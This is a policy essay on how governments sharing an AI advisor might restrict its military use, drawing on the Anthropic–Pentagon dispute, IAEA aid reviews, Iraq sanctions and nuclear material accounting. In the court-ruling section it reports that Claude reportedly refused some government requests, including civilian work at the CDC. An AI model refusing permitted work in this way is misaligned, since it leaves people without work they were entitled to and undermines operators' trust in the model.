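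The Pentagon objected mainly that a supplier should not hold a veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. In wartime, waiting for a company to answer could be dangerous. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure of what they can rely on. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* that government lawyers also said AI models are too vast and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware.

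Anthropic's limit on the Pentagon's use of Claude was, in the court's words, "purely contractual". The company could not see the department's questions to Claude, so it would have struggled to discover a breach. It also could not enforce the limit by technical means, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it, so the Pentagon had little reason to fear a sudden shutdown.

### What the courts decided

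On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation, and that Michael had written "I think we are very close here". Her ruling protected Anthropic's right to argue for its limits, but she accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes, so the military does not have to accept those limits.

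Four weeks later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the matter depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the department "deems contractually authorized and necessary".

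The two courts emphasised different facts. Lin relied on Anthropic being unable to access or change a deployed model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim about deployed models, but that the appeals court found Anthropic's influence over training and future versions sufficient. The court also cited times the model had reportedly refused government requests, though Anthropic had since resolved these problems. Lin's order describes one such episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which shows that safeguards can also interfere with civilian work.

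The case is still open. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the panel had read a law about hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could cover every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The Pentagon had planned to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

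### Who interprets the limit

Neither ruling settled what counts as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon. The parties also still disagree about how much Anthropic forbade. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC in November that the company's terms exclude battlefield management and weapons development. Those terms would forbid far more than the two exclusions in Lin's account of the final negotiations, but Michael may have had earlier or broader terms in mind.

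The alternative of allowing "all lawful uses" also requires interpretation, and leaves most of it to the user. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers, examines the deal that OpenAI made with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's designation. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons without defining "appropriate", and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. On surveillance, *All Lawful Use* argues that agencies may lawfully buy Americans' data from companies and analyse it in bulk, which AI makes far cheaper.

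OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, and that its own safeguards and staff provide further protection. The post calls the first claim doubtful because the contract's first clause allows "all lawful purposes" without fixing a date. It also notes that OpenAI had published too little about its safeguards for anyone to judge them. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the two companies' limits differ much in practice, though both claim to rule out roughly the same things.

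Lawfulness would be an even weaker limit for a shared advisor, because its users would be states, which could make a question lawful by passing a statute. If the operator interpreted the rule instead, each government would have more reason than the Pentagon to worry, because the operator would be partly accountable to that government's rivals, whereas Anthropic is an American company. A government that depended on the advisor would want to know before a crisis whether those rivals could have its questions refused.

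## Approving requests one at a time: nuclear assistance and sanctions on Iraq

If governments will not trust an operator to interpret the civilian-only rule, they could review each other's questions themselves, one at a time. Two international bodies have judged civilian requests this way. The IAEA's Technical Cooperation programme gives countries nuclear equipment, training and expert advice for peaceful use. The UN Security Council's 661 Committee decided which civilian goods Iraq could buy under sanctions.

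The IAEA programme is the closer precedent for a shared advisor because much of what it supplies is knowledge. In 2007 it spent over $93 million in 122 countries and territories. Of that, 28 per cent went to human health and less than 4 per cent to nuclear power. The programme also pays for about 1,600 people a year to study nuclear subjects abroad.

### What a state promises and what the IAEA checks

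A government that wants help from the IAEA must first sign a standard contract, the *Revised Supplementary Agreement Concerning the Provision of Technical Assistance*. It promises to use the help "only for peaceful applications of atomic energy", and not for nuclear weapons, for "the furtherance of any military purpose", or in ways that could contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. If the government and the IAEA cannot settle a disagreement about what this means, either can take it to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. By November 2024, 146 states had such an agreement, according to the IAEA.

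The promise takes its wording from Article II of the agency's Statute and is just as broad, but the checks are much narrower. The IAEA's *Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules* (1979) lists four "sensitive technological areas": enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel, producing heavy water and handling plutonium. Safeguards inspections follow only if the agency's help makes a "substantial contribution" to a project in one of these areas. The rules set no threshold for "substantial" and say that precise criteria are hard to write. The agency's staff judge case by case, and disagreements with a government go to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. A warship reactor would clearly further a military purpose, but advice on designing one need not involve any of the four areas.

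The rules also require no safeguards for information that is already public, or for conferences, training courses and general arrangements for sharing information. Fellowships and scientific visits normally need none either, although the staff must alert the Board if one amounts to a substantial contribution in a sensitive area. So the IAEA has its weakest controls on the kinds of help that most resemble an advisor's answers. This is understandable, since inspectors can't check what a visiting physicist remembers the way they can count fuel rods. Exempting published papers also does little harm because anyone can read them, but a shared advisor's best answers would be new.

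The government requesting assistance defines the project's subject and purpose, usually about a year before approval. The agency's technical departments help develop the proposal, and since 2004 its Safeguards Department has reviewed proposals for proliferation risks. A committee of the Board then considers the project, and the full Board decides. Its approval covers the whole project, typically three or four years. The 1979 rules let the Director General approve later changes if they do not alter the project's nature and main objective, except where safeguards apply. Reviewers of questions to a shared advisor would need a similar rule for follow-up questions, because a government could start by asking about an icebreaker and, through a series of small changes, end up asking about a submarine.

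### Fifty-five projects in Iran

In 2006, Iran asked for help with a heavy-water reactor near Arak, which it said would produce medical isotopes. Boureston and Lacey, in *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, put the reactor's expected output at about nine kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for one or two bombs. The agency's staff had approved the request, but the United States and other countries objected, and in November the Board declined to support it. Even then, the members softened their decision, and a news report that Boureston and Lacey cite described the request as "shelved", not "rejected".

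A month later the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran through Resolution 1737. The resolution allowed the IAEA to continue technical cooperation with Iran only for food, agricultural, medical, safety or other humanitarian purposes, or for certain work on light-water reactors, the most common kind of power reactor. The agency's staff then had to decide which of the projects open to Iran could continue. The IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007) lists the decision and the reason for each of the 55 projects. The agency let 33 proceed, stopped 10, and put the other 12 on hold except for individual activities that passed a further check.

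| Project open to Iran | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Using radiation to treat city wastewater | Proceed | Humanitarian |
| Using radiation to make cable and heat-shrinkable materials | Stop | Industrial |
| Starting up the nuclear power plant at Bushehr | Proceed | Safety |
| Planning future nuclear power stations | Stop | Future nuclear power |
| Sharing lessons on reactor safety in Asia | Case by case | Safety, but nothing on heavy-water plants |
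| Developing new polymers and composites | Case by case | Mixed purposes, and some composites are dual-use |
| Learning to design better IAEA projects | Stop | Managerial |

Most of these decisions depended on whether the project's purpose was on the Security Council's list, and few of the reasons given were about weapons. A course in project design was refused because management was not a permitted purpose, though it is hard to see how the course would help anyone build a bomb. Of the two radiation projects, the one for clean water was approved because its aim was humanitarian, while the one for cable was refused because cable is an industrial product.

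The staff also had to interpret the list. They took "safety" to mean activities that may directly protect people and the environment from radiation, and counted some work on nuclear security because the two are "intertwined". Help with Bushehr counted as safety work, although its stated aim included reliable as well as safe operation of the plant. A government that learns which words get a request approved can use them in its next one. Iran had already called the Arak proposal "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor".

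In March 2007 the Board approved the cuts by consensus, as DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007) reported. Even so, developing countries including Cuba, Indonesia and Venezuela accused the Board of using aid as a political tool, and Western diplomats answered that it could not support projects that might lead to proliferation. The Security Council had already made the contentious decision in a resolution that bound all these countries, so the Board only had to decide which projects fitted the list.

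Without a list of this kind, reviewers found it harder to refuse. In 2008 Syria asked the IAEA for a feasibility study for a nuclear power plant while the agency was investigating claims that Syria had secretly built a reactor. The United States and several other governments called approval "wholly inappropriate". The agency's Director General thought it would be inappropriate to block the project before anyone had verified the claims. The Board approved the project, and the United States did not try to stop it after the agency promised to monitor it closely.

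This reflects a disagreement about whether the answer should depend on who is asking. The head of the cooperation programme told American auditors that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in it. Boureston and Lacey want reviewers to judge a state's intent from its strategic situation and its foreign and military policy. That would make a misleading purpose easier to spot, but two governments could then get different answers to the same request. Developing countries have resisted this for years, and a state with many enemies would be unlikely to join a shared advisor on those terms.

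### Reviewers who saw only the title

The United States pays about a quarter of the programme's budget, and its nuclear laboratories check proposals for weapons risks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined these checks in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009). It found that the laboratories and the Energy Department reviewed 1,565 proposals from 1998 to 2006, but saw only the title for 1,519 of them, or 97 per cent. The IAEA kept the details confidential between itself and the requesting country while a proposal was in development.

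The reviewers flagged 43 proposals as carrying some possible risk or needing more information. These proposals included help with power reactors, research reactors and the handling of nuclear fuel. The IAEA approved at least 34 of them. Four, including Arak, were not approved, and GAO did not establish what happened to the other five, which a laboratory had assessed in a classified report. Apart from its objections to Arak, the State Department could not produce any record of what it had done about the warnings. Officials said records existed but they could not retrieve them.

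These figures do not show that the IAEA approved 34 dangerous projects, since some of the 43 may have looked harmless once the details were known, or that the remaining 1,522 were safe. The State Department argued that nobody had shown that any project in Cuba, Iran, Sudan or Syria had contributed to a weapons programme. GAO replied that the department had too little information to be fully confident of this, which seems right, since reviewers working from titles would not be expected to find much.

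More detail about a proposal did not always show whether it was risky. Some proposals might include a hot cell, a shielded chamber for handling radioactive material. A hot cell can be used to supply isotopes to a hospital or to support a weapons programme, and laboratory officials said they could not judge the risk without its exact specifications. They also thought the IAEA's four sensitive areas left out too much. Experience with an ordinary power reactor might help a country design one for making plutonium, and skill in handling radioactive materials has many uses.

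The IAEA's own reviewers presumably saw more, but GAO's auditors could not determine whether the internal review worked, because the agency would not tell them even how many proposals its Safeguards Department had found worrying.

The IAEA had no system for finding out whether former fellows still worked on peaceful projects. It surveyed some of them in 2005, mainly to improve the programme. In 2011 it introduced an electronic network for keeping in touch, but GAO later noted that joining was voluntary and that members did not have to update their location or activities.

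State Department officials reported that they were receiving fuller details of proposals before approval, and receiving them earlier. Arms Control Today's *GAO Details Nuclear Aid to Terrorism Sponsors* reported that they had hesitated over GAO's idea of a formal system for sharing proposals because of confidentiality. Governments sharing an advisor would have the same problem, since a government may be willing to tell its rivals that it has a question about batteries but not want to show them the question.

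### Does peaceful help spread the bomb?

All this checking matters only if peaceful help makes nuclear weapons more likely. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, tested this using data on the IAEA programme's projects since 1972. They reasoned that some projects lower the cost of pursuing a bomb, and so make a weapons programme more attractive. They found that states that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the processes from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel) were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The effect was statistically significant and large enough to matter.

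In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements between pairs of states and found that countries with more agreements were more likely to pursue and acquire the bomb. He argues that even innocent cooperation trains people and supplies equipment that a later government may be tempted to use, especially if it feels threatened. If he is right, a reviewer who approves a request after correctly judging it to be civilian may still help a future weapons programme.

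In both studies, the causation might run the other way. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with enrichment or reprocessing, and to sign agreements with anyone who will teach its physicists. The help would then be partly a result of its ambitions. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but governments rarely record when they first wanted a bomb.

Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), looked instead at whether a country was generating nuclear electricity or building reactors to do so. Countries with these programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries that did pursue them, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed.

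Miller accepts that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also creates political obstacles. Reactors give foreign intelligence agencies something to watch, and regular purchases from foreign companies give them a way to get inside the programme. A country that relies on imported nuclear technology also has more to lose from sanctions. Governments that feared proliferation created many of these restraints, so he suggests their fear may have been partly "a self-defeating prophecy".

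The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. Learning to reprocess fuel could raise the risk of a weapons programme even if running a power station does not. Fuhrmann's result is harder to reconcile with Miller's, since the agreements Fuhrmann studies include much ordinary cooperation on power. More important for a shared advisor, the restraints Miller describes depend on buildings and suppliers. If a state receives a reactor design as text, satellites have nothing to photograph until it starts to build, and it may no longer need the foreign companies.

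Jacques Hymans's 2011 study of Yugoslavia under its communist leader Tito offers a stranger reason for optimism. Yugoslavia was interested in a bomb and received plenty of civilian nuclear help from abroad, but its weapons effort came to little. Hymans argues that the help may have held the effort back, because foreign training and contacts made it easier for able scientists to leave badly run institutes and work elsewhere. One country can't show how common this is, and the mechanism would be no protection here, because a country would keep a shared advisor's answers even if its scientists left.

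### How one member could stop a contract

The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq through Resolution 661 in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. It set up a committee of all 15 Council members to oversee them. Under the Oil-for-Food programme, which began operating in December 1996, Iraq could sell oil and spend part of the proceeds on civilian goods. The UN controlled the money and the committee reviewed the contracts.

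The committee worked by consensus, so any member could put a contract on hold by objecting or asking for more information. The hold lasted until that member lifted it, and the others could not outvote it. The United States placed most of the holds and Britain nearly all the rest. By May 2002 the contracts on hold were worth over $5 billion.

Many of the disputed goods were ordinary, such as trucks, telephone equipment, and parts for power stations and waterworks. The philosopher Joy Gordon described several of the committee's disputes in *Cool War* (2002). The United States held up water tankers because Iraq might use them to carry chemical weapons, although UN arms experts had no objection. In early 2001 it also held up childhood vaccines because American officials feared that Iraq could extract the weakened cultures and grow something lethal from them. European specialists in biological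 weapons thought this impossible. The United States lifted the vaccine holds after newspapers reported them.

The United States had general grounds for suspicion. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had hidden a biological weapons programme from inspectors until 1995. UN weapons inspectors left the country in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002, so for almost four years they could not look for weapons work in the places where dual-use goods might end up. Some suppliers also submitted contracts without the technical details needed to judge them. But the procedure gave a worried government no reason to accept a reasonable level of risk, because delays harmed Iraqis who needed clean water and did almost no harm to the government itself.

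The reviewers also missed kickbacks. An independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, later found that Iraq's government had collected about $1.5 billion in kickbacks from companies selling it civilian goods. UN staff had told the committee about suspicious prices in dozens of contracts. The members would block trucks because an army could use them, but they did not hold these contracts over their prices, even though Iraq's government could spend the extra money on anything.

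### Replacing judgment with a list

The Security Council tried to reduce the delays by making lists. From the end of 1999 it allowed UN staff to approve listed foods, medical supplies and some other basic goods without waiting for the committee. In May 2002 Resolution 1409 changed the rule for civilian imports in general by listing the items that needed the committee's review instead of those that didn't. This Goods Review List had more than 300 pages of dual-use items with technical descriptions. UN weapons inspectors and the IAEA had ten working days to check a contract against it. If they found no listed or military item, the contract could go ahead. A listed item went to the committee with an assessment of how approval or refusal would affect security and Iraq's civilians.

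Council members now did most of their arguing while writing the list. One government could no longer hold up an unlisted pump because it had thought of a new way to misuse the equipment, and suppliers could look up the rule before signing a contract. Members still had to agree on each request for a listed item, so any one of them could still veto the goods that worried them most.

They also had to agree on changes to the list. In December 2002, at the urging of the United States, the Council revised it to cover large quantities of certain antibiotics and of atropine, with Russia and Syria abstaining. Doctors use atropine for heart problems and pesticide poisoning, but it is also an antidote to nerve gas, so an army that planned to use nerve gas would want a great deal of it. Because a hospital and an army would order the same drug, the Council used the quantity to distinguish their orders.

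A review list would suit some of the eight sample questions better than others. The members could put high-temperature turbine alloys on the list and leave wheat off, so that the wheat question would go through without a vote. The question about a neighbour's negotiating position would be much harder to list, because it involves no product or technology to describe in a technical annex. The members could also list only what they had thought of, and a shared advisor might recommend a material that did not exist when they wrote the list.

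### What the reviewers could not see

Neither body kept records showing how often independent reviewers reached the same verdict on the same request. The closest substitute is GAO's finding that the IAEA approved at least 34 of the 43 proposals that American experts had flagged, but the two sides had different information. The holds on Iraq's contracts are clearer evidence of disagreement, since governments and UN experts could consider the same tanker and differ over its risk. Reviewers agreed most easily about the Iranian projects, after the Security Council had told them which purposes to allow.

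Reviewers of a shared advisor could have better information than either body had. They could read the whole question, and perhaps the answer before the asker received it, which would solve the problem of misleading titles and missing specifications. They would still not know what the asker would do next, the uncertainty that made the Americans so suspicious of Iraq. Judging by the IAEA's missing fellows, it would be hard to find out later.

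The members would also have far more to read. The American laboratories received about 174 proposals a year and could not get proper details for most of them. The governments that own an advisor might send it that many questions in an hour. To examine each one, the members would have to limit the number of questions. Otherwise, they would have to leave most of the sorting to a list or a machine.

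## Counting nuclear material instead of judging purpose

The reviewers of Iran's projects and Iraq's contracts had to guess what a government would do with something useful. The IAEA's safeguards inspectors can do much of their work without asking what a government intends. They use *material accountancy*, which means measuring a country's uranium and plutonium and checking whether any is missing. If the members of a shared advisor wanted to use this method to stop arguing about purpose, they would need to find something about questions that they could count.

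### Why promises were not enough

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study the international control of atomic energy. Five consultants, led by the public administrator David Lilienthal, did most of the work. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) rejected the popular idea of outlawing the bomb while keeping nuclear power, because peaceful work and weapons work are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". A government with a large civilian programme would already have done most of the work needed for a bomb, and only its promise would stop it from finishing. Its neighbours would know this, and fear of a surprise attack would give them a reason to start secret programmes of their own.

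The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work, but concluded unanimously that it would not be enough on its own. A single plant for enriching uranium by gas diffusion might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank as well as read the meters. The inspectors would also have to keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants doubted that able people would take such a dreary job. They also pointed out that an inspector can't look intelligently for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of. This would be a serious problem with a shared advisor, which might tell one government about a principle that no inspector had heard of.

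Their alternative was an international authority that would carry out the dangerous activities itself and leave the safe ones to national governments. The plan depended on uranium being the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, which meant that anyone who controlled uranium controlled atomic energy. The consultants wrote that the problem therefore had "definable boundaries", and that it would be far harder if atomic energy might soon come from clay or iron.

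Governments never adopted the plan. They kept their own nuclear plants and accepted inspection, an arrangement that the consultants had thought offered no prospect of security. But the point about uranium still held. Whatever its intentions, a government needs several kilograms of the right material to build a bomb, and inspectors can weigh that material.

A shared advisor looks a little like the authority proposed in 1946, since its members would jointly own the dangerous machine. But the authority would have done the dangerous work itself, whereas national governments would take the advisor's answers and do the rest of the work at home.

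### From listed items to all nuclear material

The IAEA's early safeguards were *item-specific*. Under *The Agency's Safeguards System* (INFCIRC/66, 1968), they apply to particular items, such as an imported reactor, its fuel and the plutonium that forms in the fuel. The government promises not to use those items to further any military purpose, as in Article II of the agency's Statute. A plant that the government builds itself and runs on its own uranium is not covered unless the government volunteers it. The agency still applied agreements of this type in India, Israel and Pakistan in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

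The promise was about purpose, but the inspections already depended on quantity. INFCIRC/66 measures nuclear material in "effective kilograms". For most enriched uranium, this is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, the share that can easily sustain a chain reaction. A tonne of ordinary power-station fuel, enriched to 4 per cent, therefore counts as 1.6 effective kilograms, while a tonne of uranium enriched to 90 per cent counts as 810. A reactor with no more than one effective kilogram gets no routine inspections. If it has more than 60, inspectors may come at any time.

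The Non-Proliferation Treaty required wider safeguards, and in 1972 the IAEA published the model agreement for them as INFCIRC/153. These comprehensive agreements cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, whoever supplied it, from the point at which it is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. But the drafters also made the forbidden use much narrower than "any military purpose", which helped make the rule clearer. The safeguards have the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that nobody diverts the material to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. A state may even withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that isn't explosive, such as fuelling a submarine.

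INFCIRC/153 defines its objective as the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material from peaceful activities to explosives "or for purposes unknown". Because of the last phrase, inspectors don't have to show that missing plutonium went into a bomb, or that anyone meant it to. Plutonium counts as diverted if it has left peaceful use and the government can't say where it went.

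Article 77 of the Euratom treaty requires the European Commission to satisfy itself that nuclear materials "are not diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users" (European Union, *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 2016). The article doesn't list any forbidden uses, so an inspector only has to decide whether a use matches the user's declaration, not whether it is civilian. The rule for a shared advisor could work the same way. A ministry would declare that it wanted a reactor design for an icebreaker, and the other members could complain if the design was used in a submarine.

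Euratom can check declarations because it can track nuclear material in a way that nobody could track a reactor design. The European Commission has been updating the detailed rules for tracking this material, partly because member countries now produce, use and trade more of it.

### How the account works

Inspectors treat a plant rather as an auditor treats a bank. They draw a boundary around it, or around part of it, and the operator measures all the nuclear material inside. For the next period, usually a year, the operator records whatever enters and leaves. Then the operator measures the stock again, and the inspectors check the records and take measurements of their own. The result is a single figure:

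material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If it finds only 570 kg, 30 kg is unaccounted for.

In a store of sealed fuel rods, the gap between the amount of nuclear material recorded and the amount found should be zero, because people can count rods. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, inspectors expect a nonzero gap, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary. Powder sticks in cracks and pipes, scrap is hard to measure, and every instrument has some error. The gap can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium. Inspectors therefore need to know how large a gap should worry them and how soon they should detect it.

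For size, the agency uses a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material at which it can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 per cent or above). For timing, the goals reflect how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives them as one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for material in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The agency's estimates assume that the state already has the necessary workshops and has tested everything else. Because the agency makes this pessimistic assumption about every state, it doesn't have to rank governments by trustworthiness.

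People still dispute the thresholds. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, for cutting the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. Moore estimates that just halving the plutonium figure would require inspections about twice as often, which member states would have to pay for. The choice of threshold is therefore partly political. But once governments have agreed on 8 kg, Russian and American inspectors can both check whether a quantity of plutonium reaches it by weighing the material.

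### Eight kilograms in eight tonnes

Noticing that 8 kg is missing from a large plant is much harder. The IAEA's outside advisers recommended that inspectors have a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, and that false alarms occur less than 5 per cent of the time when nothing has been diverted. The example below applies the 95 per cent standard to a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure the total to within 1 per cent.

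1. One per cent of 8,000 kg is 80 kg. This is the *standard error*, the typical size of the gap that measurement alone would produce.
2. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, an honest plant will show a gap above 1.645 standard errors only 5 per cent of the time. The inspectors therefore set the alarm at 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg.
3. A real loss adds to whatever gap the errors produce. To set off the alarm 95 per cent of the time, the loss has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 standard errors.
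4. The total is 3.29 × 80, or about 263 kg. That is 33 significant quantities.

Smaller losses can also set off the alarm, but less reliably:

| Plutonium actually missing | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg (one significant quantity) | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

The alarm is hardly more likely to sound when one bomb's worth is missing than when nothing is. Inspectors could instead set the threshold at 8 kg, but a plant that had diverted nothing would then trigger the alarm in about 46 years out of 100. In *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) warn that operators who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore them or switch the system off.

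The example resembles the reprocessing plant that Japan planned at Rokkasho, which would extract plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. In 1990 the MIT researcher Marvin Miller did the same calculation for that plant and got 246 kg. The IAEA had by then accepted that it could not reliably detect the loss of 8 kg from such plants, and used a looser standard based on what its instruments could do. Kuperman and colleagues found no progress on the basic problem, because the expected error at reprocessing plants was still 1 per cent in 2001.

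If the plant counted its material every week, only about 154 kg would pass through between counts, and on the same arithmetic inspectors could detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg. But cleaning out a large plant and measuring everything takes around a week, which would leave no time to process fuel. Operators can use instruments to estimate the material in the pipes while the plant runs, which is faster but less accurate. Inspectors also use seals and cameras, so their overall chance of catching a thief is better than the table implies, though Kuperman and colleagues note that neither works well among a reprocessing plant's many pipes, valves and tanks.

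### When the books did not balance

Real gaps have taken years to explain. A fuel plant at Tokai, Japan, began operating in 1988, and by 1994 its accounts were short by about 69 kg of plutonium. The operator said that powder had stuck to the equipment. It had built a system to measure the powder in place, but the measurements were uncertain by about 15 per cent, so even if all 69 kg was stuck in the plant, the inspectors could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. They wanted the operator to cut open the sealed boxes where its staff handled the plutonium, but it refused until a pressure group made the gap public. By November 1996, after spending $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, the operator had reduced the gap to under 10 kg.

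In 2004 and 2005, a pipe leaked at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant whose operator had described its accounting as the most advanced in the world. The pipe fed one of the tanks used to measure the material the plant received, and the spilt liquid contained about 190 kg of plutonium. Lyman notes that the accounting staff noticed a problem before the safety instruments detected it, but only eight months after the leak began.

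Neither plant turned out to have lost plutonium to a bomb-maker. Even a good count leaves room for dispute, because a gap might mean theft, a leak or residue in the equipment. But the dispute is about where the plutonium is, and someone can eventually settle it by cutting open equipment and weighing what is inside, so no one had to decide whether Japan was a peaceful country.

### Material that nobody declared

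Nuclear material accounting covers only the material that someone has recorded. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted comprehensive safeguards, yet after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, explains that the agency had understood its task as checking the material and sites that governments declared. It could therefore find Iraq's accounts in order and still miss the programme. Roberts counts four prominent cases of illicit nuclear activity in which the agency seems to have met its formal timing goals, but it detected the violations in only one, North Korea.

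In 1993 the agency began a programme to strengthen safeguards, which led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol gives the agency more information and wider access, so inspectors can look for undeclared material as well as check the declared stock. By 2012, 115 of the 181 countries with safeguards agreements had an additional protocol in force.

If the inspectors then find no sign of diversion or secret work anywhere in the country, the agency can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. It may then inspect some declared plants less intensively, because anyone who diverted material would need a secret plant to turn it into a bomb, and the agency is confident that none exists. Kuperman and colleagues question that confidence, and add that a state could send the material to a plant in another country.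 By 2005, the agency's head of safeguards had conceded that the protocol could not guarantee that inspectors would discover all secret activities.

Searching for hidden material also brings back some of the judgment that counting had avoided. The agency now maps the technical routes by which each state could obtain a bomb's worth of material. According to its glossary, this involves no judgment about whether the state intends to take any of them. This limits what the agency judges, but a conclusion about a whole country still depends on how well many pieces of evidence fit together, and Roberts worries that judging states rather than facilities will make verification more political.

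Iran shows how much the method depends on access, even for declared material. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. The agency estimated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent just before the attacks, roughly ten significant quantities. By November 2025 inspectors had been unable to check that stock for five months. Without a new measurement to compare with the estimate, they could not say whether any uranium was missing.

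### What could anyone count in a question?

Use of a shared advisor could be counted more exactly than material in a plutonium plant, where powder left in the pipes can go uncounted. The operator's logs could record exactly how many questions each member had asked, how long the machine had worked on them and how long the answers were. The members would have more difficulty finding a count that was related to military use.

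The number of questions is the easiest thing to limit. But 8 kg of plutonium is a useful threshold because a bomb needs a certain amount of material, however clever its designer is, and no military project needs a minimum number of questions. One member could ask for the design of an entire ship reactor in a single question, while another asked a thousand questions about wheat. If the limit were ten questions a month, everyone would learn to write very long ones. The members could define a question as one request on one subject, but then they would have to agree on where each subject ends.

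Computing time is harder to cheat, since difficult problems tend to need more of it. A cap might keep a member from working through thousands of candidate turbine alloys, but it would also hold back the search for a vaccine. It might not stop a member from finding a flaw in hospital software, which could take the advisor less than a minute. The cap would also restrict less as the advisor improved, because a better system could get the same answer from less computing, whereas the properties of uranium-235 don't change. The members would have to keep lowering the cap, and each time they would argue about it as governments argue about significant quantities.

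A rule for the advisor might use a unit similar to effective kilograms, which weight uranium by its enrichment, and count an hour on turbine alloys as a hundred hours on wheat. An instrument can measure enrichment, but somebody would have to decide how military each subject is, so the quantity test would include a content test.

A limit on length would slow some engineering work, since the full design of a ship reactor takes a great many drawings and a member would have to collect them a page at a time. But a page is plenty for the composition of an alloy, and a sentence might be enough to say what a neighbour would concede in a border negotiation. Even twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from more than a million (2^20 = 1,048,576). The length of an answer limits how many possibilities it can distinguish, but not how useful it is to know the right one.

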